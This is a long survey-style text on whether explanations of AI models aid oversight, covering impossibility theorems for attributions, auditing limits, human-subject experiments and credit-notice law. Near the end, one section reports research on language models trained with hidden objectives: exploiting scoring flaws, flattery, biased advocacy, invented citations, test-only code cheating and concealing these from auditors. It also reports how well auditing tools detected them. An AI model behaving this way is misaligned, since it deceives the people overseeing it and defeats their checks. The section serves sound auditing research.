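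Limiting how steep the curve can be doesn't solve the problem. Even when a model stays within a tiny distance of a straight line, its gradient can be uninformative, because a ripple too small to notice in the scores can have a misleading slope at one point. The overseer also needs a limit on curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. If the slope changes by at most β per unit, the score at distance u is within βu²/2 of the straight-line prediction. With β = 0.0002, the applicant's score at £40,000 would have to be between 0.69 and 0.71.

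### Results for each method

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for four kinds of explanation, using independent averaging for SHAP.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Smooth functions, even with limited slope | Functions with limited slope and curvature |
| SHAP | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with less than 100% precision | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
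| Anchor with 100% precision | | Trees of any depth |
| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth; functions with limited slope, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

The result for SHAP is the least obvious, because Shapley values depend on how the model treats the whole population. However, the whole population affects them only through the model's average output. The rest of the calculation uses only cases that share at least one exact input value with the applicant. If the inputs are continuous, a random sample contains practically no such cases, and a deep enough tree can treat those cases differently from everyone else.

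SHAP fails even for the models that should suit it best, those that add up a separate curve for each input. In these models, each Shapley value is the height of one curve at the applicant's value for that input, minus the curve's average height. If the curve can jump anywhere, its height at £30,000 gives no information about its height at £30,001.

A tree with K levels has at most 2^K different scores, so it can't isolate an unlimited number of cases. This limit makes SHAP informative, but the proof relies on a sample of about 2^K cases, which is 32 for a tree with five levels and about a million for one with 20.

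An anchor with 100% precision gives the overseer a region where the decision is known. So does the closest counterfactual, because every case nearer to the applicant must get the same decision as the applicant. Common software doesn't guarantee that an anchor has 100% precision or that a counterfactual is the closest one. Where one explanation is uninformative, collecting any finite number of them doesn't help, although the proof for anchors assumes that their regions don't overlap.

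### How far these theorems reach

The theorems cover tabular data, such as credit files, and Günther and colleagues leave text and language models to future work. The negative results also assume that the overseer knows of no limit on the model's complexity. Every real model has some limit, but it helps the overseer only if she knows what it is.

The definition also requires certainty, so the negative results are weaker than they may sound. Suppose an anchor for approval has 95% precision. It counts as uninformative because a complex enough model could have this precision and still refuse all ten applicants whom an auditor happens to pick from the anchor's region. But if the model is fixed before the auditor picks at random, the chance of ten refusals is about one in ten trillion. Günther and colleagues suggest extending their framework to conclusions that hold with high probability. They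 also accept that uninformative explanations can be useful for exploring data or debugging code.

### Why a regression over the whole population is different

In the delegation game of the previous section, the overseer sees a regression of the model's scores on a few inputs over the whole population. The regression coefficients a and b satisfy one equation for each input xⱼ in the explanation:

average of (f(x) − a − b·x) · xⱼ = 0

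A complex enough model could still produce any scores on a finite sample and offset them outside the sample to keep the averages the same, so this regression would also fail the test that Günther and colleagues propose. But the regulator in the game wants to control averages, and the regression determines those exactly.

A lender can't change these averages much by altering the model for a few people. Suppose the regulator requires an average score of 0.51 for applicants with a credit line, and the lender prefers 0.65. No score can rise by more than 1, so the lender would have to change the scores of at least 14% of those applicants. Outsiders can also estimate the average from a sample, however complex the model is. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, the average for 300 randomly chosen applicants will be within about 0.06 of the true average at least 95% of the time.

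The regression still doesn't determine any one person's score, so it can't replace a local explanation.

### When attributions do no better than guessing

Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation excludes any behaviour. A loan applicant usually has a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise their score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP and integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at questions like this for moderately flexible models, such as neural networks.

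They treat the question as a choice between two hypotheses, for example that the score rises with income near this applicant, or that it falls. Someone who sees only the attributions has to decide between them. Specificity is the chance of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the second is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem is

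specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignored the model and tossed a coin would score 0.5 on both, which already reaches this limit.

The theorem applies to any attribution method that meets two conditions. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Second, when the model is a sum of separate curves, one per input, each input's attribution must depend only on that input's curve. The reference usually includes people very unlike the applicant, so someone could change the model's behaviour for those people until an input's attribution takes any chosen value, without changing the model's behaviour for the applicant or anyone similar.

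A positive attribution for income therefore doesn't mean that more income would help, and an attribution of zero doesn't mean that income is irrelevant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival, a conclusion that requires further assumptions.

Trained models may rarely resemble the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a family of simple curves with one random coefficient. The attribution had the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained neural networks on eight standard datasets and used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, LIME and a smoothed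 version of gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

Standard attributions can fail for reasons other than flexibility. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different impossibility result for very simple functions, where a single group of correlated inputs is enough to cause failure. It proposes attributing the output to groups of inputs instead of to each input separately.

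Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that gradients are informative about sufficiently small changes. This is compatible with the result that gradients are uninformative about other cases, because how small is sufficient depends on the model's curvature, which the gradient doesn't measure.

Someone who can run the model has a simpler option, which is to try many altered cases. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs this takes if the model's slope has a known limit L. To detect whether the output changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, n random trials succeed with probability

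1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and never give a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials detect the change 92% of the time. For ten inputs that may act together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the number rises to roughly 20,000. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so this works best for an overseer with a specific suspicion.

### Checking explanations from the outside

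Many recipients can't run the model. Rejected job applicants, for example, might pool the decisions and explanations they received and check whether the explanations are consistent with the decisions. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how much data such a group would need. The auditor in the paper receives randomly drawn cases with the model's decision and explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or see inside the model.

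In the auditing framework, each explanation is a simple rule that applies within a region around one case. For an anchor, the rule is a single decision, and for gradients and LIME it is a linear formula. An explanation is consistent if its rule matches the model's decisions for nearly everyone in its region, and the auditor tries to estimate the share of explanations that are inconsistent. SHAP doesn't fit this framework, because it isn't clear what region or rule a set of Shapley values describes.

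The auditor can test a rule only on cases inside its region, so the amount of data the audit needs depends largely on the size of the regions. If λ is the share of the population inside the smallest region, the number of cases needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that no auditor can guarantee doing much better. In the lender example, the anchor "has a past default" covers half of all applicants, so a few dozen cases would give a fair test. If a region covered one applicant in a million, the auditor would need about ten million cases to expect ten inside it.

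Regions can become this small when a model has many inputs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example where the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation either is wrong for at least a sixth of the cases in its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is about one case in 20,000 with ten inputs and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

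Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that such explanations are genuine. Anchors for data with few inputs are an exception because the method tries to make their regions large. *Learning Conditional Averages* (2026) studies a more general learning problem that includes auditing anchors and also supports the conclusion that very small regions require very large samples.

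Consistent explanations can pass an audit and still mislead. A provider could get a perfect score by limiting each explanation's region to the one case it explains.

### When explanations make an audit cheaper

Explanations can save an auditor a lot of work if the provider is truthful and the auditor can choose the cases. In *XAudit* (2022), Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri study an auditor who wants to know whether a model's decisions are sensitive to one input, such as sex or postcode. The auditor knows the model's type and receives a correct explanation with every answer.

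Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of cases that differ only in the suspect input. If changing that input alters the decision for 1% of pairs, testing about 300 pairs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one such pair.

If the model is linear and the provider returns the closest counterfactual, a single query is enough to identify the inputs that don't affect the model's output. The shortest path from any case to a linear model's decision boundary changes each input in proportion to its weight, so an input that stays the same in the counterfactual must have a weight of zero.

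For decision trees, the explanation was the path of conditions that led to the decision, which reveals part of the tree. With a 1,030-node tree on a credit dataset, the auditor needed an average of 54 queries to find out whether sex mattered, compared with 905 for random testing. For a 552-node income model, the averages were 9 and 299. Anchors saved no queries in the worst case, since they may cover only cases whose decisions the auditor could already infer. With more typical anchors, learning a linear income model to the same accuracy took less than half as many queries.

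These results are compatible with the pessimistic ones because the auditor in *XAudit* uses trusted explanations to learn about the model, while the job applicants were trying to find out whether they could trust the explanations. The reduction in queries also depends on knowing the type of model, and the single-query result applies only to linear models, which an overseer might be able to read without explanations.

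If the provider may be lying, most of the advantage disappears. Yadav and colleagues point out that an auditor can't detect a provider who answers every query from a different model. If the decisions are genuine but the anchors may be false, the auditor can check an anchor's precision by sampling from its region. Their formula requires about 18,000 samples to measure that precision to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, far more than the 300 pairs needed to test the suspect input directly. They therefore recommend ignoring the anchors when the provider is likely to lie.

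### Explanations between opponents

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, argue that an explanation's value depends on whether its provider and recipient want the same thing. Their interests align when developers debug their own model, and largely align when a company builds a skin cancer detection tool for doctors. In both cases, the people involved can try several explanation methods and keep the most helpful one.

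When a bank refuses an applicant, the applicant may use its explanation to challenge the decision. The bank therefore has a reason to give an explanation that is hard to challenge, and, like other providers, it can shape the explanation it gives. Someone who advises the same person repeatedly can lose that person's trust by giving bad reasons, but this matters less when the applicant deals with the bank only once.

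Bordt and colleagues argue that a complex model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner can't check an explanation against that reason the way a court can compare a witness's statement with what happened. On a German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different correct counterfactuals for each person. If a bank chose one of these as its explanation, an examiner who objected couldn't show that it was false. Even with the source code and training data, the examiner could only check that the explanation was consistent with the model and that the bank had used a recognised method properly.

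An examiner has to be able to run the model to check even basic consistency. Bordt and colleagues argue that once she can run it, the provider's explanations are useless and she should test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups on data she has chosen herself.

This claim is too strong if the provider is known to be truthful, because *XAudit* shows that explanations can reduce the number of tests. They also object mainly to explanations that the provider controls. They accept that an examiner's own tests may resemble explanation methods, and say that what matters is who designs and runs them. A regulator who chose the inputs for a regression, picked the applicants and ran the model on them would meet that condition.

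### What would make checking feasible

The most direct remedy is to give the auditor more access. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg propose a third-party auditor who could see more of the model than its users can, perhaps including its parameters or training data, without the provider having to disclose these to the public. Even letting the auditor choose test cases would help, because the auditor could then fill a small region with altered cases instead of waiting for real applicants to fall inside it.

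Cryptography can let outsiders check how an explanation was produced while the model stays secret. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the provider first publishes a commitment, a string that ties it to one set of parameters without revealing them. With each decision, the provider supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the explanation came from the committed model by the agreed procedure but reveals nothing else about the model. For small neural networks and standard LIME, the proof took at most 1.5 minutes to produce and 0.12 seconds to check.

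A proof that the provider ran LIME correctly on its decision model would stop it from using a different model for explanations, a switch that the auditor in *XAudit* couldn't detect. The proof wouldn't make the explanation informative, because it doesn't limit the model's behaviour for other applicants. The parties would also still have to agree on suitable settings beforehand.

A stability guarantee would address that problem. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients become informative if the provider also reports a distance r and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within it. The overseer then needs a curvature limit only near the case at hand, not for the whole model. A provider could instead guarantee that the decision stays the same within a certain distance of the applicant, which would work like an anchor with 100% precision. The recipient must be able to trust the guarantee,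 and Yadav and colleagues note that a developer could cryptographically prove a single stability distance for the whole model, once and in advance. However, that distance has to hold for every applicant, so it may be very small if some applicants are close to the cut-off.

Explanations that covered larger regions would be easier to check, even for people without access to the model. If a regulator required every explanation to cover at least 1% of applicants, a random sample of 1,000 would include about ten people in even the smallest region. Providers would then have to admit they had no accurate explanation for some decisions, because in cases like the nested spheres no linear rule is both accurate and that broad.

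## Whether people oversee better with explanations

An explanation can be accurate and easy to verify and still do nothing for oversight, if the person who reads it judges the model no better than before. Researchers test this by giving people the same AI advice with and without explanations. They measure three outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

- Understanding: whether people can predict what the model will output.
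- Reliance: whether people accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance.
- Fault-finding: whether people notice that the model has a general defect, such as judging x-rays by a hospital's label.

### Pricing apartments with a readable model

People can understand a model better and still be worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) describe four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants used a linear formula to help them estimate the selling prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The formula used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. Everyone saw the same facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices,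 so only the presentation of the model differed.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then priced twelve more. A fifth of them had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments tested whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model's formula adds $350,000 for every bathroom and doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms. One of the two, an invented apartment, had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price.

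People who saw the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's outputs, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. On the ten ordinary apartments, both groups would have done better by copying the model. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see the coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who couldn't.

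A second experiment, with 750 people and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results. In both experiments, people did worst with the version that showed eight coefficients. They predicted the model's output less accurately, strayed further from its good predictions and made larger errors. The researchers had not planned that comparison.

Two further experiments suggest why showing the coefficients did harm. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own price for every apartment before they learned that there was a model. Seeing the coefficients then no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some of the 800 participants saw a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates and essentially removed the gap between people who saw the coefficients and people who didn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and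 colleagues think the numbers had distracted people from how unusual the apartment was.

They suggest helping someone who reviews one case after another by flagging unusual cases, asking for the reviewer's own judgement first, and hiding the model's details until the reviewer asks for them. But they also note that they designed the traps by reading the coefficients, which would have been harder with a black box. Rudin's case for readable models may therefore hold for an examiner who has time to study the model, even if the same coefficients distract a busy reviewer. The experiments covered only laypeople and one kind of model.

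### Accepting wrong advice

Many studies have found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out that the AI in these studies was more accurate than the people it advised. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people with the AI's help 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Anything that makes people defer to such an AI will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it. The pattern was the same in the apartment experiments, where Bansal and colleagues give the average error as $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the model and $200,000 for the model alone.

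They therefore ran experiments in which people and AI were about equally good at the tasks. The 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted words that either LIME or a human expert had picked as influential. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

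Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of its answer.

These averages conceal two opposite effects. Explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right, but on the beer reviews and logic questions it made them less accurate when the AI was wrong. If the AI is right in a share q of cases, the overall change in accuracy is

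change = q · (gain when the AI is right) − (1 − q) · (loss when the AI is wrong)

When the AI is right 84% of the time (q = 0.84), a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels out a loss of 5.25 points on its wrong ones. A study that reports only average accuracy could therefore show no effect even though people had become much worse at catching errors, which is what matters most to an overseer.

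Book reviews were the exception: explaining the AI's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that they therefore learned to rely on it less.

The researchers also tried giving the case for the second-best answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because they could doubt the AI's answer without knowing the right one. Participants still liked the expert-written version. For beer reviews, 70% called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. User satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether explanations improve decisions.

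Explanations may not protect medical professionals from bad AI advice either. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* found that explanations did not significantly change how closely prescribers followed an AI's suggestion. It cites an earlier study of psychiatric medication in which explanations did not keep users from being misled by deliberately poor advice.

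### The cost of checking

Explanations do sometimes reduce over-reliance. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether checking the AI is worth the effort. In a simple version of this idea, a person checks when

(chance that the AI is wrong) × (cost of a mistake) > (effort of checking)

If the AI is wrong one time in ten and a mistake costs a dollar, checking an answer is worth at most ten cents of effort. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking easier, and in many experiments it doesn't. For example, to check an AI's explanation of a reading-comprehension answer, a person has to read the passage, which is about as much work as answering the question without help.

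Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether explanations reduce over-reliance on AI in five studies with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. On easy mazes, explanations made no difference to over-reliance. On harder mazes, where solving the task alone took much more effort, explanations reduced it. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to understand. People also relied less on wrong answers when a correct answer earned them more money.

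*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) reports that, in a factory inspection task, people identified defects in 200 product images more precisely with an explainable AI than with a black-box one. Both groups took about 4.5 seconds per image, so any checking they did added little time.

A loan officer can check a reason such as "two missed payments" against the applicant's file in seconds. This shows whether the applicant missed the payments, but not whether that affected the model's output. An attribution of −0.07 for a credit line is much harder to check because the officer would have to run the model.

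### Average effects across studies

Haag's 2026 meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, gives the most direct estimate of how much explanations add. It combines 33 experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between given options. It reports effects as Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. It also reports I², the share of the variation between results that goes beyond sampling error.

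| Comparison | Participants | g (95% interval) | I² |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.52 means that the average person given advice with an explanation does better than about 70% of people given no help. A g of 0.09 means that the average person given advice with an explanation does better than about 54% of people given only the advice, where 50% would mean no difference. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the advice.

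Even the average effect of 0.09 may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, for instance from poor randomisation or selective reporting, but only 0.05 in studies with a low risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect was 0.11 for attributions, 0.07 for explanations by example and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could be due to chance. Five unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies.

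Haag's studies mostly tested traditional kinds of explanation. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) cover generative AI. They used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53). But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, person or AI (g = −0.35). An overseer who can overrule an AI may therefore make its decisions less accurate on average.

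In the same analysis, AI that gave explanations was associated with larger gains over people working alone. This is weaker evidence than Haag's, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory, and they did only small checks of the agents' work.

Reviews of medical studies disagree, partly because they count different things. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found 13 studies of how explanations affect performance. Five reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies. In one of its examples, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with AI-assisted diagnosis that included explanations.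 A rise like that may come mostly from the AI's diagnosis rather than the explanations, as in the first row of Haag's results.

Explanations might work better if people also learned whether their decisions were right. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed 74 studies to explore this, but only ten of them gave such feedback and none varied it experimentally. Bansal and colleagues gave people this feedback after every review and still found no gain from explanations.

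### Finding a false cue

These experiments all concern single decisions. An overseer who approves a model needs to know whether it has a general fault, and may not know what fault to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting false cues in image models that estimated bone age from hand x-rays, graded knee x-rays or identified dog breeds.

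The researchers added one of three cues to the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand x-ray of a child before puberty. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes moved more than 85% of them into the chosen class, and as sound if no cue moved more than 10%.

They then tried three types of explanation:

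- Attributions, shown as highlights on the image. They tested four methods, including plain gradients and integrated gradients.
- Concept tests, which measure how much a model's output depends on a concept that the user names in advance, such as "stripes". The method was TCAV.
- Training examples, ranked by how much they influenced a given output.

When the researchers knew the cue and looked at images that contained it, attributions and concept tests could reveal the tag and the stripes but had trouble with the blur. When the images did not contain the cue, or the user did not think to test for it, none of the methods reliably revealed it.

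Attributions also raised false alarms. On tagged dog photographs, plain gradients matched the tag's location with a similarity of 0.71 (where 1 is a perfect match) for the model that relied on the tag, and 0.76 for a sound model that ignored it. A user who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model was faulty. Concept tests were less prone to this error.

Adebayo and colleagues tested what people would do with these explanations by asking 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half the participants had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

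| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attributions (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and the concept tests rejected the faulty model. Without the warning, attributions and concept tests lowered its rating only from 4 to 3, a neutral answer that would not stop anyone from deploying it. Among people who saw no explanation, the warning lowered the sound model's rating from 4 to 3 but left the faulty model's at 4.

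*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some methods may be able to detect unknown cues. It measures how much explanations of faulty models differ from those of sound ones, but an overseer often has no sound version of the model to compare with.

These results fit the successes described earlier, such as finding the word "portable" on x-rays, because those cues were visible in the inputs that people examined. They also suggest that an overseer should first list suspected cues with someone who knows the subject, then collect inputs that contain them and use the tools to explain the class that each cue might favour.

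### Audits of language models with planted faults

Researchers have run similar tests on language models. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. They then had four teams investigate the model without telling them the objective. Three teams found it. Four teams are too few to compare many tools, and a team can't repeat the exercise once it knows the answer.

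Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit as often as needed. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess.

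The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and another language model counted the audit as a success if any guess was right. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

The best tools had a helper model write many varied prompts and collected the replies, without explaining anything. One asked the overseen model to continue plain text outside the chat format, which raised success to 58.0%. Another had it write the user's next message (53.2%), and a third supplied the opening words of its reply (51.6%). Without the helper, these techniques were no better than chat.

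Five other tools used the model's internals. Three describe what is happening inside the model: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into predicted words. The other two alter the model's activations to make it more honest or more likely to confess. The average benefit of these five tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

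| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success from internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The attempt to make models more honest cut overall success to 22.3%, which lowers these averages. Activation oracles were among the better internal tools and beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

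Simplified explanations can still help a lot in particular cases. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with activation oracles. The autoencoder's features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent a subject to ask about. However, two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15 of 16 audits. This model was also one of 12 that Sheshadri and colleagues had used to develop their tools, so the results may be better than an auditor would get on a new model.

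Tools that produced relevant evidence often failed to help. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute this partly to the agent ignoring some tools and being distracted by others. It never used basic text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. Models that the researchers had steered towards honesty often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

The agent also failed to turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. Similarly, explanations helped participants in the x-ray and dog-breed research most when they already knew what to look for. A more capable agent than Claude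 Haiku 4.5 might do better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow.

### How closely planted faults resemble real ones

Researchers plant faults in models so that they know what an audit should find, but planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. The models in *AuditBench* learned their behaviours through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas a fault that develops over a long training process may be more spread out. The text-completion tool also worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding more than 80% of the time. It probably prompted those models to reproduce text like their training documents, and a real fault may not come from such documents.

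The false cues in the image models were also unusually strong, since each could change most of a model's decisions. In practice, a false cue might affect only a few patients or work only in combination with another input, as the credit line does in the two-input lender's model.

Planted faults can also be harder to find than real ones. The *AuditBench* models were trained to resist direct questions and tests. These may uncover an accidental fault, such as a credit score's reliance on postcodes, because the model has not been trained to deny it. On the hardest *AuditBench* models, those trained on conversations and more strongly trained not to confess, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. By contrast, GPT-6 Astra nearly always found the flaws planted in the stroke models described earlier, which could not hide them.

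The scoring also differs from a real audit. The *AuditBench* agent was told there was something to find, and it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. A regulator doesn't know whether a model has a fault and must investigate every false lead, so the false-alarm rate on sound models matters as much as the success rate on faulty ones.

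## Explanations that regulators and courts require

Most laws on explaining AI decisions require the explanation to go to the person affected, who can use it to contest the decision. Supervisors who want to judge a whole model rely more on guidance than on these laws.

| Rule | Who explains to whom | What they provide | Oversight task |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | Specific principal reasons | Contest one decision |
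| Colorado's AI law, from January 2027 | Bank to customer | The data behind a refusal | Contest one decision |
| EU data protection law | Company to the person affected | How it used their data to reach the decision | Contest one decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Organisation using the AI to the person affected | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Contest one decision |
| US bank guidance SR 26-2 | Model developers to the bank's validators | Evidence of a sound design, which may include interpretability measures | Approve a model |

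### Reasons for refusing credit

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other traits. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires a lender to give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to receive them, within 30 days of receiving a completed application. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this requirement, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not comply, so a lender that used a language model could not pass on the model's explanation without checking that it was faithful.

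A lender must disclose a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see its relevance. The standard is otherwise undemanding. A notice may give "length of residence" as a reason without stating that the applicant's was too short. The commentary doesn't require a specific number of reasons, but it states that more than four are unlikely to help.

The CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice requirements apply to anyone who acts against a person because of a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers as well as lenders. A lender that relied on a credit score must disclose up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. These factors explain only the credit score, which may be one of several inputs to the lender's model, so the Equal Credit Opportunity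 Act still requires the lender to give the applicant its own reasons for the decision.

### From attributions to reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons, both suited to a scorecard that awards points for each factor. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. The lender then reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

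The choice of comparison group can change the main reason. In this invented example, the pass mark is 90 and the applicant scores 65.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 50 | 41 |
| Credit card balances | 25 | 40 | 39 |
| Years at current address | 10 | 12 | 12 |

The applicant falls furthest short on payment history when compared with all applicants (20 points), but on card balances when compared with those who just passed (14 points). If the lender reports both reasons, the choice of comparison group changes only their order. But if the model has 500 inputs, that choice could determine which four reasons the applicant sees. Someone who wants to qualify next time probably learns more from a comparison with people who just passed.

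A complex model doesn't award points for each factor, so the lender needs attributions instead. Shapley values with independent averaging are a natural extension of the commentary's methods, because they give these same shortfalls when a model adds up a separate curve for each input. A lender could produce its reasons in five steps:

1. Choose the comparison group.
2. Calculate each input's attribution relative to that group.
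3. Set aside the inputs that raised the score and rank the rest by how much they lowered it.
4. Combine related inputs and describe each group in ordinary words.
5. Report the top few.

Combining inputs in step 4 can also change the order. Suppose three measures of late payment each lower a score by 0.02, and high card balances lower it by 0.05. Balances come first if the lender ranks the inputs separately, but late payments come first if it combines the three measures. The commentary doesn't address this choice, but it does constrain step 2 by requiring that the reasons relate only to factors the system scored. Conditional averaging can give a nonzero attribution to an input the model ignores, and a lender could not report that input as a reason.

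Interactions between inputs cause a further problem. Suppose the two-input lender approves applicants who score at least 0.75, and an applicant with a past default and no credit line scores 0.5. Only applicants with no past default and no credit line are approved, so they form the second comparison group.

| Comparison group | Group's average score | Past default | No credit line |
|---|---|---|---|
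| All applicants | 0.65 | −0.135 | −0.015 |
| Applicants who passed | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0 |

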